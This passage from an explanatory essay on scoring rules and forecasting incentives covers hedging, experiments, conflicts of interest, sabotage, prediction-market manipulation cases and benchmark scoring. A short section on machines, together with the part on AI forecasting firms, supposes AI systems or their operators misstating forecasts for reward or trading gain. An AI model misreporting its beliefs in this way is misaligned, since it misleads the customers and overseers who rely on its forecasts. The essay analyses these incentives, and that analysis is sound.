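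p(1 − r)u′(W₁) = (1 − p)r u′(W₀).

Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(W₁)/u′(W₀).

When a forecaster has a stake she cannot influence, her stated odds are her believed odds multiplied by the ratio of what an extra dollar is worth to her in the two outcomes. Kadane and Winkler analysed such stakes in 1988, and Armantier and Treich derived this relationship for every smooth, strictly proper rule.

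Suppose Ann's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has half as much money. If she believes frost has a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, she should report odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. An honest report would pay her $75 either way, while a report of 67% pays $89 after a frost and $56 otherwise. Her expected payment is about $3 lower than with an honest report, but the extra $14 after a frost is worth more to her than the $19 she loses without one.

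Cutting the payment doesn't help, because the ratio then depends only on her other wealth. A larger payment changes her report, as the table shows.

| Largest possible payment | Best report if she believes 50% | Best report if she believes 70% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 67% | 82% |
| $100,000 | 59% | 75% |
| $250,000 | 55% | 70% |
| $1,000,000 | 52% | 65% |

At $250,000, Ann reports her 70% belief honestly, but only by coincidence. She then receives $100,000 more if the frost comes than if it doesn't, which exactly replaces what she loses to the frost, so a dollar is worth the same to her in both outcomes. With a larger payment, she understates the probability.

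### Risk aversion without a stake

The understatement at $1,000,000 comes from the risk in the payment itself. The same risk led the earlier forecaster, who had no other money, to report 65% instead of 70%. An honest report pays more in the more likely outcome, so an extra dollar is worth less to her in that outcome, and she states lower odds for it.

Armantier and Treich prove that every risk-averse forecaster with no stake moves her report towards 50%, under any proper rule that pays the same in both outcomes for a report of 50%. The more risk averse she is, the further she moves it. A forecaster who enjoys risk moves her report away from 50%. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* credits Winkler and Murphy with showing in 1970, for some specific utility functions, that such a forecaster reports very sharp probabilities.

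Very small payments nearly remove this distortion, but Armantier and Treich show that for some utility functions, reducing a large payment initially increases the distortion.

### An experiment with dice

To test these predictions, Armantier and Treich recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, in 2009. Each subject considered 30 events that depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice. The dice fixed each event's true probability, which ranged from 3% to 90%, so the researchers could compare it with the subject's report.

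The subjects chose from a table of 149 pairs of payments, with one payment for each outcome, rather than stating probabilities directly. The researchers had calculated these payments from the Brier score. After the subjects chose, the researchers drew one event at random and paid each subject according to her choice for that event. In the control group, the largest payment was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9.

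Two groups also received a fixed bonus if the event happened. With a bonus of 2,000 francs, theory predicts that any risk-averse subject will report a probability of 25% correctly, because an honest report then leaves her with 3,750 francs whether or not the event happens. She should overstate lower probabilities and understate higher ones. With a bonus of 8,000 francs, she is richer if the event happens, whatever she reports, so she should understate every probability.

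Two further groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. One group got back twice the bet if the event happened, and the other got back four times the bet. This should affect reports in a surprising way. Suppose a winning bet earns a profit of k francs per franc. A subject who bets some of her money but not all of it will adjust the bet until one more franc makes no difference, which means that

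pk u′(W₁) = (1 − p)u′(W₀).

When we substitute this into the formula for the best report, her belief cancels out and leaves r = 1/(1 + k). She should state the probability at which the bet would be fair, which is 50% if winning doubles her bet and 25% if winning quadruples it. Her forecast therefore tells the sponsor nothing about her belief, although he could learn something from the size of her bet.

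The table gives the results for the simplest events. Its last column comes from the curve that Armantier and Treich fitted to each group's reports.

| Group | Probability reported correctly: predicted | Probability reported correctly: observed | Fitted report for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 48% | 84% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 25% | 43% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | None | 39% | 74% |
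| Bet that can double | 50% | 49% | 78% |
| Bet that can quadruple | 25% | 40% | 73% |
| Forecast payments ten times larger | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Hypothetical payments, flat fee | No prediction | 50% | 88% |

The bonuses lowered the reports, but by less than predicted, and had little visible effect on reports for the least likely events. Subjects who could bet did not give the same report for every event, but those who bet more on an event understated its probability more. Some subjects may have hedged only partly or ignored the bonus.

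Raising the forecast payments tenfold distorted the reports more than any bonus did. At that level, the largest payment was slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary, and the fitted report for an event with a 90% probability fell to 67%. Subjects who knew they would receive a flat fee were less biased than the control group, but their reports varied more and contained more obvious mistakes.

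Risk aversion can't fully explain these results. In the control group, the fitted report for a 90% event was about 84%, but only about 76% when the researchers described the event in terms of the sum of the two dice, which made its probability harder to work out. The payments and the true probability were the same, so under the standard theory the reports should have matched. Armantier and Treich suggest that subjects disliked uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

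### Whether people notice the chance to hedge

The instructions in the dice experiment spelled out the bonus, but people may miss a less obvious chance to hedge. In many economics experiments, subjects play a game and also earn money for predicting what other players will do, so they could use the prediction to insure their earnings from the game. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (*Belief elicitation in experiments*, 2010) tested whether they do.

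The researchers compared subjects who could be paid for both the prediction and the game with subjects who would be paid for only one, which a computer chose at random at the end. Subjects in the second group couldn't hedge, because they never received money from both tasks. The researchers doubled this group's exchange rate to keep expected earnings similar.

In their first game, a player could take a safe 10 points or trust a partner, which earned her 14 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if he didn't. Each player also guessed how many of the nine others in the session would cooperate as partners, and could earn up to 15 points under a quadratic rule. A player who wanted to hedge could trust her partner but guess a lower number than she expected.

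Nobody seems to have hedged. Of the 30 subjects who could, 16 trusted their partners, compared with 17 of the 30 who couldn't. Among those who trusted, the average guess was 6.13 in the first group and 6.18 in the second. But Blanco and colleagues calculated that, with typical risk aversion, hedging was worthwhile in this game only for a narrow range of beliefs.

They therefore designed a second game to make hedging obvious. Two players each chose X or Y. If their choices differed, the player who chose X earned 16 points and the other earned 14. If their choices matched, neither earned points for the choice. Each player also guessed the other's choice and could earn up to 15 points for a correct guess. A player who chose X and guessed X with full confidence was sure to earn at least 15 points, either 15 for the guess if the other player chose X or 16 for the choice if the other player chose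 Y.

Of the 40 subjects who could hedge, 13 combined their choice and guess in this way, as did 12 of the 74 who couldn't. Those 12 apparently did so because of confusion, random choice or a wish to be right on at least one task. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The subjects' written explanations are stronger evidence. The chance to hedge was described by 15 of the 40 who had it and 2 of the 74 who didn't.

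Some players noticed the opportunity to hedge but didn't take it. They expected the other player to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and confidently guessed X. Paying for guesses had changed their beliefs and their play, even though they reported their beliefs honestly.

This second game shows that people can spot an obvious hedge, but it doesn't measure how much they distort forecasts under a proper scoring rule. Blanco and colleagues chose a payment that rewards exaggerated confidence because it made hedging easier to detect. When they added a guess with a guaranteed payment to a simpler version of the game, many subjects chose it and hedging almost disappeared, although hedging would have paid more.

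Paying for one task at random solves the problem only if the sponsor controls both payments. He doesn't control the consequences of the frost, which Ann bears whether or not he pays her for her forecast.

### Payment in lottery tickets

A sponsor can also reward a forecast with a chance of a prize instead of a sum of money. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, propose a simple method. With the Brier score, the sponsor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards a fixed prize if the forecaster's score is below that number. A forecaster who states 70% has a 91% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 51% chance if it doesn't.

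If the forecaster has no stake in the event, her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because her report can change only her chance of winning a fixed prize, as in the lotteries for contest prizes in the previous section. That chance is one minus her expected Brier score, so she does best by reporting honestly.

The method doesn't remove Ann's reason to hedge, because the prize is worth more to her after a frost. Her stated odds are now her believed odds multiplied by the ratio of the prize's value to her in the two outcomes. If the prize is $10,000 and she believes frost has a 50% chance, her best report is 66%, close to the 67% she gives for a small cash payment. Armantier and Treich note that lottery tickets remove the distortion only if the sponsor also pays the stake in tickets. An experimenter can do this when the stake is a bonus, but it isn't possible when the stake is a vineyard.

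Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that no method based on the rates at which people trade money between outcomes can reliably recover beliefs if the sponsor doesn't observe the stakes. For example, Ann and a neighbour with no vineyard both state 67% for a small payment, but Ann believes 50% and her neighbour believes 67%. The sponsor can't tell them apart unless he knows who owns the vineyard.

Evidence on lottery payments is mixed even when subjects have no outside stake. Subjects in Hossain and Okui's experiments gave reports closer to the true probability under the lottery rule than under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same in a near replication that assigned different people to each rule.

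Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, examined whether the lottery rule's incentives make people honest. They found that subjects misreported more when they had information about the incentives, usually by moving towards the centre. When subjects chose directly among the lotteries on offer, most did not pick the one that is best in theory. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported error rates above 40% when subjects had clear information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Subjects were most honest when the researchers withheld the numbers describing the incentives.

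The researchers attribute the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives. For example, suppose a subject believes an event has a 20% chance of happening. Reporting 30% instead of 20% lowers her chance of winning the prize from 96% to 91% if the event doesn't happen, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it does. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%, because she is four times as likely to lose the 5 percentage points as to gain the 15. But the false report could look better to her if she compares only the sizes of the loss and the gain.

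These results are compatible with Hossain and Okui's, because paying in lottery tickets may produce better reports than paying in money even though explaining either method in detail makes reports worse. An experimenter with inexperienced subjects may therefore do best to tell them that honest reporting is in their interest and leave out the formula. This is less likely to work with experienced contestants, who have a reason to study the rules.

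### Which results apply to machines

The fixed-stake result requires no assumption about how people value money. If developers train an AI system to maximize its average reward, and that reward is a proper score plus an amount that depends only on the outcome, honest reports are still optimal, however large the amount is.

The marginal-utility formula applies to an AI system only if its objective is a nonlinear function of its score. If developers reward a system with the square root of one minus its Brier score on each forecast, its best report for an event with a 70% chance is about 65%, the same as for the forecaster with no other money. If they reward a trading system with the logarithm of its final wealth, including what it earns from forecasts, its best reports are the same as Ann's.

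If developers instead average the Brier score over thousands of independent forecasts before taking the square root, the distortion almost disappears, because no single forecast changes the average enough for the square root's curvature to matter. The errors that Danz and colleagues found may not carry over to AI systems, which can learn from rewards over many forecasts without having to judge a table of payments in advance.

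## Stakes the forecaster can influence

A stake that Ann can't affect, such as her vineyard's exposure to frost, gives her no reason to misreport if she values money linearly, as the examples below assume. But if her report changes what she gains, she may misstate her belief to influence a reader. If she can change the event itself, she may bring about the outcome that suits her forecast.

### Gaining from being believed

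*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks experts how likely an extreme weather event is and then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company wants the city to spend more, while one who owns property that the barriers would devalue wants it to spend less.

Suppose Ann is the only expert and has ties to the construction company. The city pays her a dollars times one minus her Brier score. It believes whatever she states and spends in proportion, so she also gains b dollars if she moves its probability from 0 to 1, and proportionally less for smaller moves. If she believes p and states r, she expects

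a(1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²) + br.

This is a constant outside benefit like the one in the first section. Its rate is b/a in units of Brier score, and she does best to exaggerate by half of that:

r = p + b/(2a).

If a is $100 and b is $20, she overstates the probability by 0.1. This costs her $1 in forecast payments and earns her $2 from construction.

The city can reduce the exaggeration by paying more for accuracy. To keep the exaggeration below a chosen size s, a must be greater than b/(2s). Keeping it below one percentage point requires a to be more than 50 times b, or more than $1,000 in this example.

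Under the Brier score, the exaggeration is the same size at every probability, so Ann reports a believed 1% as 11%. The log score works better for rare disasters. If the city pays a times the log score, her best report satisfies

r = p + (b/a) × r(1 − r).

With the same a and b, she reports a believed 50% as about 55%, but a believed 1% as only 1.25%.

If the city knows b, it can cancel Ann's gain by charging her b times her stated probability. Alternatively, it can leave the payment alone and subtract 0.1 from her report. Each extra point she states still raises the city's estimate by a point, so she still exaggerates by 0.1. Except near 0 and 100%, where the correction fails, the city recovers her belief exactly, so she loses $1 by exaggerating and misleads no one.

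As with hedging, the correction fails if the city doesn't know who has a stake, because a report of 60% could be an honest 60% or an inflated 50%. Companies face the same problem when they base strategic decisions on internal forecasts, a case that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) mentions.

### How the decision responds to the forecast

The same stake can cause a much larger distortion if the decision is all or nothing. Suppose the city builds the barrier only if Ann states at least 50%, and the contract is worth $20 to her. If her true belief p is below 50%, stating 50% lowers her expected payment by 100 × (0.5 − p)² dollars. This loss is less than $20 whenever p is above about 5%, so she states 50% even if she believes 6%. The city would have to pay her $2,000 times one minus her Brier score to stop her from adding more than 10 percentage points, and $200,000 times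 one minus her Brier score to stop her from adding more than one point.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if a decision depends on experts' beliefs at all, no finite budget can guarantee that stakes like Ann's won't distort it. They consider a city whose spending rises by ℓ dollars for each unit of the experts' average probability. With n experts and a total budget of β, and ignoring constants, the smallest distortion in spending that any payment scheme can guarantee is

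(γ/β) × ℓ²/n,

where γ is the sum of the experts' stakes per dollar spent. The slope ℓ counts twice because a steeper response increases what each expert gains by exaggerating and also magnifies the effect of her exaggeration on spending.

Adding experts helps because each has less influence on the average, but only if the new experts have little at stake. If each new expert has the same stake as the others, γ grows as fast as n and the benefit disappears. Wüthrich and colleagues also point out that dividing a fixed budget among more experts gives each less reason to work on her forecast. Their payment scheme, which comes close to the theoretical limit for a family of decision rules, concentrates the incentives where the decision responds most to the reports.

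Bribes are easier to prevent than private stakes. If the construction company promises an expert a share of whatever the city spends, it has to pay that share even on what the city would have spent anyway. When the city's budget for forecasts is large enough, a bribe costs the company more than it gains from the extra spending, so a rational company doesn't offer one.

A forecaster can want to influence a decision even when her only reward is her score. Suppose a company asks Ann how likely each of two products is to succeed, launches one, and scores her forecast for that product. She thinks the first has a 50% chance of failure and the second 90%. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so she has a reason to steer the company towards the probable failure. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that the company can remove this incentive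 by making several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. An easily predicted product helps all of them equally, so none of them gains by steering the company towards it.

### What it is worth to change the outcome

Early work on proper scoring rules excluded forecasters who can affect the event. McCarthy stated in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor her client could influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. But many people who know enough to forecast an event can also affect it.

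Suppose Ann manages a software project and states a probability r that it will finish on time. Her employer pays her a times one minus her Brier score. She receives a(1 − (1 − r)²) if it finishes on time and a(1 − r²) if it doesn't. The difference is

a(2r − 1),

which is what she gains by turning a "no" into a "yes" after reporting. If r is below 50%, this is negative, and she gains a(1 − 2r) by turning a "yes" into a "no".

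If she can fix the outcome before she reports, she can state 0 or 100% and collect the full a. An honest report without interference would earn her a(1 − p(1 − p)) on average. Fixing the outcome therefore pays whenever it costs her less than

a × p(1 − p).

The table shows both amounts when a is $100.

| Ann's honest belief | Turning a "no" into a "yes" after reporting honestly | Fixing the outcome before reporting |
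|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $25 |
| 70% | $40 | $21 |
| 90% | $80 | $9 |
| 99% | $98 | $1 |

When Ann is nearly certain that the event will happen, fixing the outcome in advance is worth little to her, because the event will probably happen without her help. But if she has already reported 99% and then learns that the event is about to fail, making it happen is worth almost the full payment.

A forecaster who fixes the outcome in advance earns the same amount whichever way she fixes it. Delaying a project is usually easier than finishing it on time, so if she acts for the sake of the score, she will probably choose delay.

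Partial influence is enough to create the problem. If the forecaster reports honestly, moving the chance of success from 50% to either 60% or 40% raises her expected payment by $1, and moving it from 80% to 90% raises it by $7. Because her reports are honest, a check of her calibration wouldn't reveal that she had changed the chance of success.

### Rules that never reward sabotage

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, look for payments that give forecasters no reason to harm the sponsor, or principal. They call such payments principal-aligned. Their examples of what can go wrong are a market on terrorist attacks that encourages terrorism and a company's internal market on a product release that encourages sabotage.

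A bonus is enough to remove Ann's incentive to sabotage her project. Under the Brier payment, the most she can gain by turning success into failure is a, when her report r is 0. If her employer pays her an extra a when the project finishes on time, success is worth 2ar more to her than failure. This difference is never negative, so she never gains from sabotage. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so her best report is still the honest one.

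*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to the time a task takes. In its model, a worker shares information with a manager, who predicts the completion time, and the worker then chooses how hard to work. Suppose both are paid 100 minus the squared error of the prediction in days. If the manager predicts six days and the worker could finish in four, the worker earns 96 by finishing then and 100 by waiting until the sixth day.

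Their remedy adds a penalty for every day the task takes. One payment of this kind is

200 − 20t + 2tf − f²,

where t is the actual time in days and f is the prediction. The best prediction is still the expected time. With a prediction of six days, the worker now earns 132 by finishing in four days and 116 by finishing in six. He also has no reason to hide information from the manager, because both of them do better with an accurate prediction. A simpler payment of 2f − t would make him work quickly, but he would want the manager to predict as long a time as possible.

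The bonus removes the reward for sabotage but increases the reward for faking success. If Ann has stated 70% and the project is late, making it look on time earns her an extra $40 under the plain Brier payment and an extra $140 with the bonus. Bacon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can claim to have finished an unfinished task. A sponsor who adds a bonus therefore needs a reliable way to check the outcome.

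The sponsor must also know which outcome he prefers, although Shi and colleagues extend their results to cases where others are unsure of his preferences or where forecasters can take only certain actions. The bonus cancels only the incentive that his own payments create, so a manager who has bet elsewhere against her own project may still gain by delaying it.

### How a market maker pays traders

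A prediction market lets people trade contracts whose value depends on an event, and the contract price serves as a forecast. Many of these markets use a market maker, usually a computer program, that is always ready to trade. Robin Hanson proposed the standard design in 2003. In this design, each trader replaces the current market probability with her own and receives her score minus the previous trader's score (*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, 2018).

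Suppose the market stands at 50%, Ann believes 70%, and the market maker uses the Brier score with a equal to $100. If she moves the price to 70%, she gains $16 if the event happens and loses $24 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain $4. Her report can't change the previous trader's score, so if she trades only once and has no other stake, she does best by moving the price to what she believes.

Each trader in effect pays off the one before her, so the market maker pays only for the difference between the final price and the opening one. If the market opens at 50%, he can't lose more than $25, however many people trade. Most markets of this type use the log score instead. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives a trader's payoff as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the new to the old probability of the outcome that occurred.

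This low cost makes sabotage expensive to prevent. An employee who finds the price at 50% could lower it to zero, and would then be $100 better off if her company's product failed than if it succeeded. To cancel this incentive, the company would have to promise her a $100 bonus for success. If it promised the same to 50 employees, it would owe $5,000 when the product succeeded, compared with at most $25 for the market alone. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, with n forecasters, a payment scheme that never rewards harmful actions can cost on the order of n times as much as one that sometimes does.

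*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade in a market and then vote on the event it predicts, so each can vote for the outcome that pays her. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, Freeman and co-authors showed in 2017 that if such a market limits how much each person can spend, the stage after trading can be designed to keep the reported outcome truthful.

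Traders who can return to the market have another reason to mislead. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) describe bluffing, in which a trader hides her true belief, hoping to correct the price later at a profit.

### Whether manipulated prices last

Suppose Ann wants the city to see a high probability of flooding, but the city now gets its forecast from a market instead of asking her. She believes the probability is 70%, and the market price is already 70%. Pushing the price to 80% costs her $1 in expectation. Anyone else who believes 70% can expect to gain that dollar by pushing the price back. If someone does so before the city looks, Ann still has an expected loss of $1, and the city sees 70%.

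Early studies suggested that other traders correct distorted prices. Hanson, Oprea and Porter reported in 2006 that traders with an incentive to distort the price in a laboratory market failed to make it less accurate, because other traders allowed for the bias. Rhode and Strumpf used historical records and a field experiment to study American election markets, and found that attempts to move prices usually had only brief effects.

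A more recent study by Rasooly and Rozzi, which Wüthrich and colleagues cite, found manipulated prices that lasted 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little trading. The studies may well be compatible, because a presidential election attracts many traders who will quickly notice a wrong price, while an expected profit of $1 on an obscure question may attract nobody. Many of the questions that companies and cities want advice on are obscure.

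The effect of a stake also depends on whether other traders know about it. Chen, Gao, Goldstein and Kash analysed a market in which one trader gains from the final price. If everyone knows about her stake, there are often equilibria in which her trades still reveal all her information, although being believed costs her money. If others are unsure whether she has a stake, and it could be large, her trades may no longer reveal what she knows. The city in the earlier example also had to know about Ann's stake to correct her reports.

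### Tampering with the data source

Contracts pay out according to a designated source, so a trader who can alter that source doesn't need to change the event. In April 2026, Météo-France, the French weather service, filed a complaint about suspected tampering at its station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Polymarket, a large online prediction market, was using the station's readings to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris.

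*France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes sudden temperature jumps of 4°C and 5°C on the evenings of April 6 and April 15. On the second evening, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after the day's warmest hours had passed. The two Polymarket contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, each drawing more than twice the usual amount. One trader made over $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the high for April 15, though this doesn't prove that the trader tampered with the sensor. Paris prosecutors opened a cybercrime investigation on May 4, according to Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026).

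The potential harm was much larger than that trader's profit, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. On April 19, Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with readings from Le Bourget Airport, but this only moved the incentive for tampering to another station. Using the median of three stations would be safer, because someone would usually have to tamper with two of them to control the result.

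In November 2025, Polymarket was taking bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, and it used a map of the war from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, to decide the outcome. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance, the bet paid out, and the advance then vanished from the map. The institute disavowed the edit and removed an employee, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The timing suggests a link with the bets but doesn't establish who profited. According to the institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, the map now carries a notice while staff are editing it, and readers shouldn't treat it as the institute's assessment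 for the day until the editing is finished.

Some of those who bet on the capture stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, which implies that they paid about 0.3 cents for a contract worth $1. A forecaster paid by Brier score gains most from fixing an outcome she would otherwise give a 50% chance, whereas a trader gains most per dollar from fixing one that the rest of the market considers nearly impossible. The trader can also buy more contracts if others will sell them, so her gain has no fixed limit, while Ann's is limited to $100.

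Traders can also pressure the people who report events. The Bloomberg article mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Trading on inside information is a separate problem. It may be illegal and unfair to other traders, but it tends to move the price towards the truth. The Straits Times' *France blocks access to betting site Polymarket* reports that American prosecutors have charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president.

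### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster can change an event just by publishing a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) points out that a prediction of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 0.3 + 0.5r when Ann publishes a probability of r, because depositors react to her forecast. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 60%, which gives her an expected Brier score of 0.24. If she publishes 100%, the chance of failure rises to 80% and her expected score improves to 0.20. The Brier score, though strictly proper, therefore rewards her for publishing a forecast she doesn't believe and making the bank more likely to fail. The 2022 paper proposes a class of scoring rules that removes this incentive in its model. Accuracy may also be the wrong goal for such forecasts.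 Sempere and Lawsen note that the Ebola forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one.

### Firms that sell forecasts and trade on them

Some companies that sell AI forecasts also bet on the same kinds of events. FutureSearch, whose system finished fifth in a Metaculus tournament that ended in September 2026, sells forecasts. It also trades on Kalshi, an American prediction market, when its AI disagrees with the market price. The Hindustan Times reported that its portfolio had grown by 6% since June from an initial $100,000. That gain of about $6,000 is more than the $5,000 prize the tournament's human entrants shared. A developer at Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

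Other firms' forecasts influence trading through their customers. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told the Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, said some customers already use its system when making trading decisions.

Trading on one's own forecasts isn't misconduct, and it gives a firm a strong reason to be accurate. Whether it also gives the firm a reason to misreport depends on how long the firm plans to hold its contracts. If it plans to hold them until the event is decided, and its forecast affects neither the event nor the official ruling on it, its stake is like Ann's vineyard. If it plans to sell earlier, it gains when customers believe its forecast and push up the price.

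Suppose a firm holds 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens, and the market price rises by one cent for every ten percentage points the firm adds to its published forecast. Raising the forecast from 0 to 1 would then add $10,000 (b in the formula) to the value of its position. If the firm's Brier score affects its future business as much as a payment with a equal to $100,000 would, its best report is five percentage points above its true belief. A firm that is still buying has the opposite incentive, because it gains if the price stays low until it has finished, and it may prefer to publish nothing.

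Customers could correct for such a stake if they knew the firm's position and when it planned to sell. Banning the firm from trading for a set period after each forecast would reduce the incentive to misreport even if customers lacked this information, provided the forecast's effect on the price faded before the period ended.

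## How the choice of questions changes the best report

The fourth condition for honest reports is that neither a forecaster's reports nor the outcomes may affect which questions count, or how much they count. Forecasting sites break this condition when they let people choose what to answer, and researchers break it when they test forecasters only on questions that have already resolved. Some forecasters exploit these violations deliberately. In other cases nobody notices them, and forecasters whose habits happen to suit the way questions are selected get better scores.

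The choice of questions can affect scores far more than skill does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared the forecasts of seven AI models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to support a general rule, as the paper acknowledges, but the question also mattered far more than the model in the paper's other two question sets.

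### Skipping the hard questions

Suppose a site ranks forecasters by their average Brier score and lets them choose their questions. Five of its ten questions have a 50% chance of resolving "yes" and five have a 95% chance. Ann knows all ten probabilities. If she reports all ten honestly, she expects 0.25 on each toss-up and 0.0475 on each of the others, an average of 0.149. If she skips the toss-ups, her expected average improves to 0.0475.

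Each probability Ann states is honest, but she ranks higher by withholding half of what she knows. Even someone who wrongly stated 85% on the five easy questions and skipped the rest would expect a score of 0.058, far better than a perfect forecaster who answered all ten.

Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasters whose average is p(1 − p) should expect to worsen it by answering any question to which they assign a probability between p and 1 − p. Once Ann's average is 0.0475, she should therefore skip any question she puts between 5% and 95%. If she states a probability between 22% and 78%, her average gets worse whatever the outcome, because even the better of the two possible scores is above 0.0475.

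People can also gain this advantage by accident. Someone who answers only questions in her own field will get a good average score if that field is predictable. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a mean Brier score can make the same person look more or less expert depending on the events she chooses.

### Compulsory answers and imputed scores

The simplest remedy is to require an answer to every question, but the sponsor can't make people think about questions that don't interest them, and specialists may leave.

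A sponsor can instead allow skipped questions and assign a forecast to each one. One example is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI models' forecasts with people's. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), models must answer 95% of the questions to appear in ForecastBench's ranking, and a missing forecast counts as 50%. That gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster never expects an honest answer to score worse than that, so she can't expect to gain by skipping a question.

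Sempere and Lawsen suggest assuming that a forecaster agrees with the crowd's median until she makes her own forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a similar method, in which the researchers gave a participant who joined a question late the median score of the other forecasters in her group for the days she had missed. Under such a rule, if the median forecaster honestly states 50% on the toss-ups, Ann averages 0.149 whether she answers them or not.

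With this method, a forecaster who knows less than the crowd gains by staying silent. Suppose the crowd has good reason to state 80% on a question and Ann has no idea. Her own 50% would score 0.25, but by staying silent she gets an expected score of 0.16. The sponsor loses nothing, but Ann's score overstates her skill. Sempere and Lawsen also note that the method doesn't reward people for forecasting before there is a crowd to agree with. But it does penalize anyone who leaves a bad median uncorrected.

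### Peer scores

Under peer scores, a forecaster gains little from easy questions, because everyone does well on them. She may still have a reason to skip questions, depending on whether the site averages her peer scores or adds them up.

If the site averages her scores, Ann should answer only when she expects to beat the others by more than she usually does. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows it won't happen. Stating 0% would gain her only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to gain more than 0.05 per question, so a good forecaster would lower her average by correcting the crowd.

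Adding up the scores removes this problem, because any expected gain improves the total. But it also rewards forecasters who answer as many questions as possible without thinking. If three rivals state 20%, 50% and 80%, their Brier scores average 0.31 whatever happens. Ann can state the average, 50%, and score 0.25 without knowing anything about the question. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast never scores worse than the rivals do on average. One of them, then among Metaculus' top 50 forecasters, thought that a newcomer who copied the median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Copying also makes the crowd's forecast slower to change, because many old copies dilute new information.

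Peer scores also allow deliberate cheating. Ann could open extra accounts to make terrible forecasts on the questions she has answered. This would raise her peer scores, but also those of everyone else who answered the same questions. Sempere and Lawsen note that the trick therefore works best on questions few others choose.

A peer score also depends on who the peers are. To compare AI systems that answered different questions, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts each question's mean Brier score. But a system can beat the mean more easily on a question that only weak systems answered.

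### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench deals with unequal rivals by estimating how hard each question is. Its formula, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes it, is

adjusted score = Brier score − γᵢ + γ̄,

where γᵢ is the estimated difficulty of question i and γ̄ is a reference value for average difficulty. A forecaster loses less for a poor score on a hard question and gains less for a good score on an easy one.

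Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench estimates difficulty in two ways. For questions taken from prediction platforms, the difficulty γᵢ is the Brier score of the market's forecast. If the market stood at 60% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16. For questions generated from statistical series, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. If only weak models answered a question, the method uses their poor scores on other questions to avoid mistaking their weakness for difficulty.

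Dominus reports that a group of superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 market questions, compared with 0.1003 for the market, a difference of −0.0173. Adding August 2026's γ̄ of 0.0769 to this difference gives an adjusted score of 0.0596.

For market questions, Ann's report doesn't affect γᵢ unless she also trades in the market, so the adjustment leaves her best report unchanged. But the adjustment still assumes that one number describes a question's difficulty for everyone. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. Luck explains part of this, because someone less confident than the market is penalized less when an outcome with a low market price happens. But the pattern also appeared when Dominus sorted questions by market price alone. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the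 price was near 50%, so an entrant who answered mainly uncertain questions would look better than she was.

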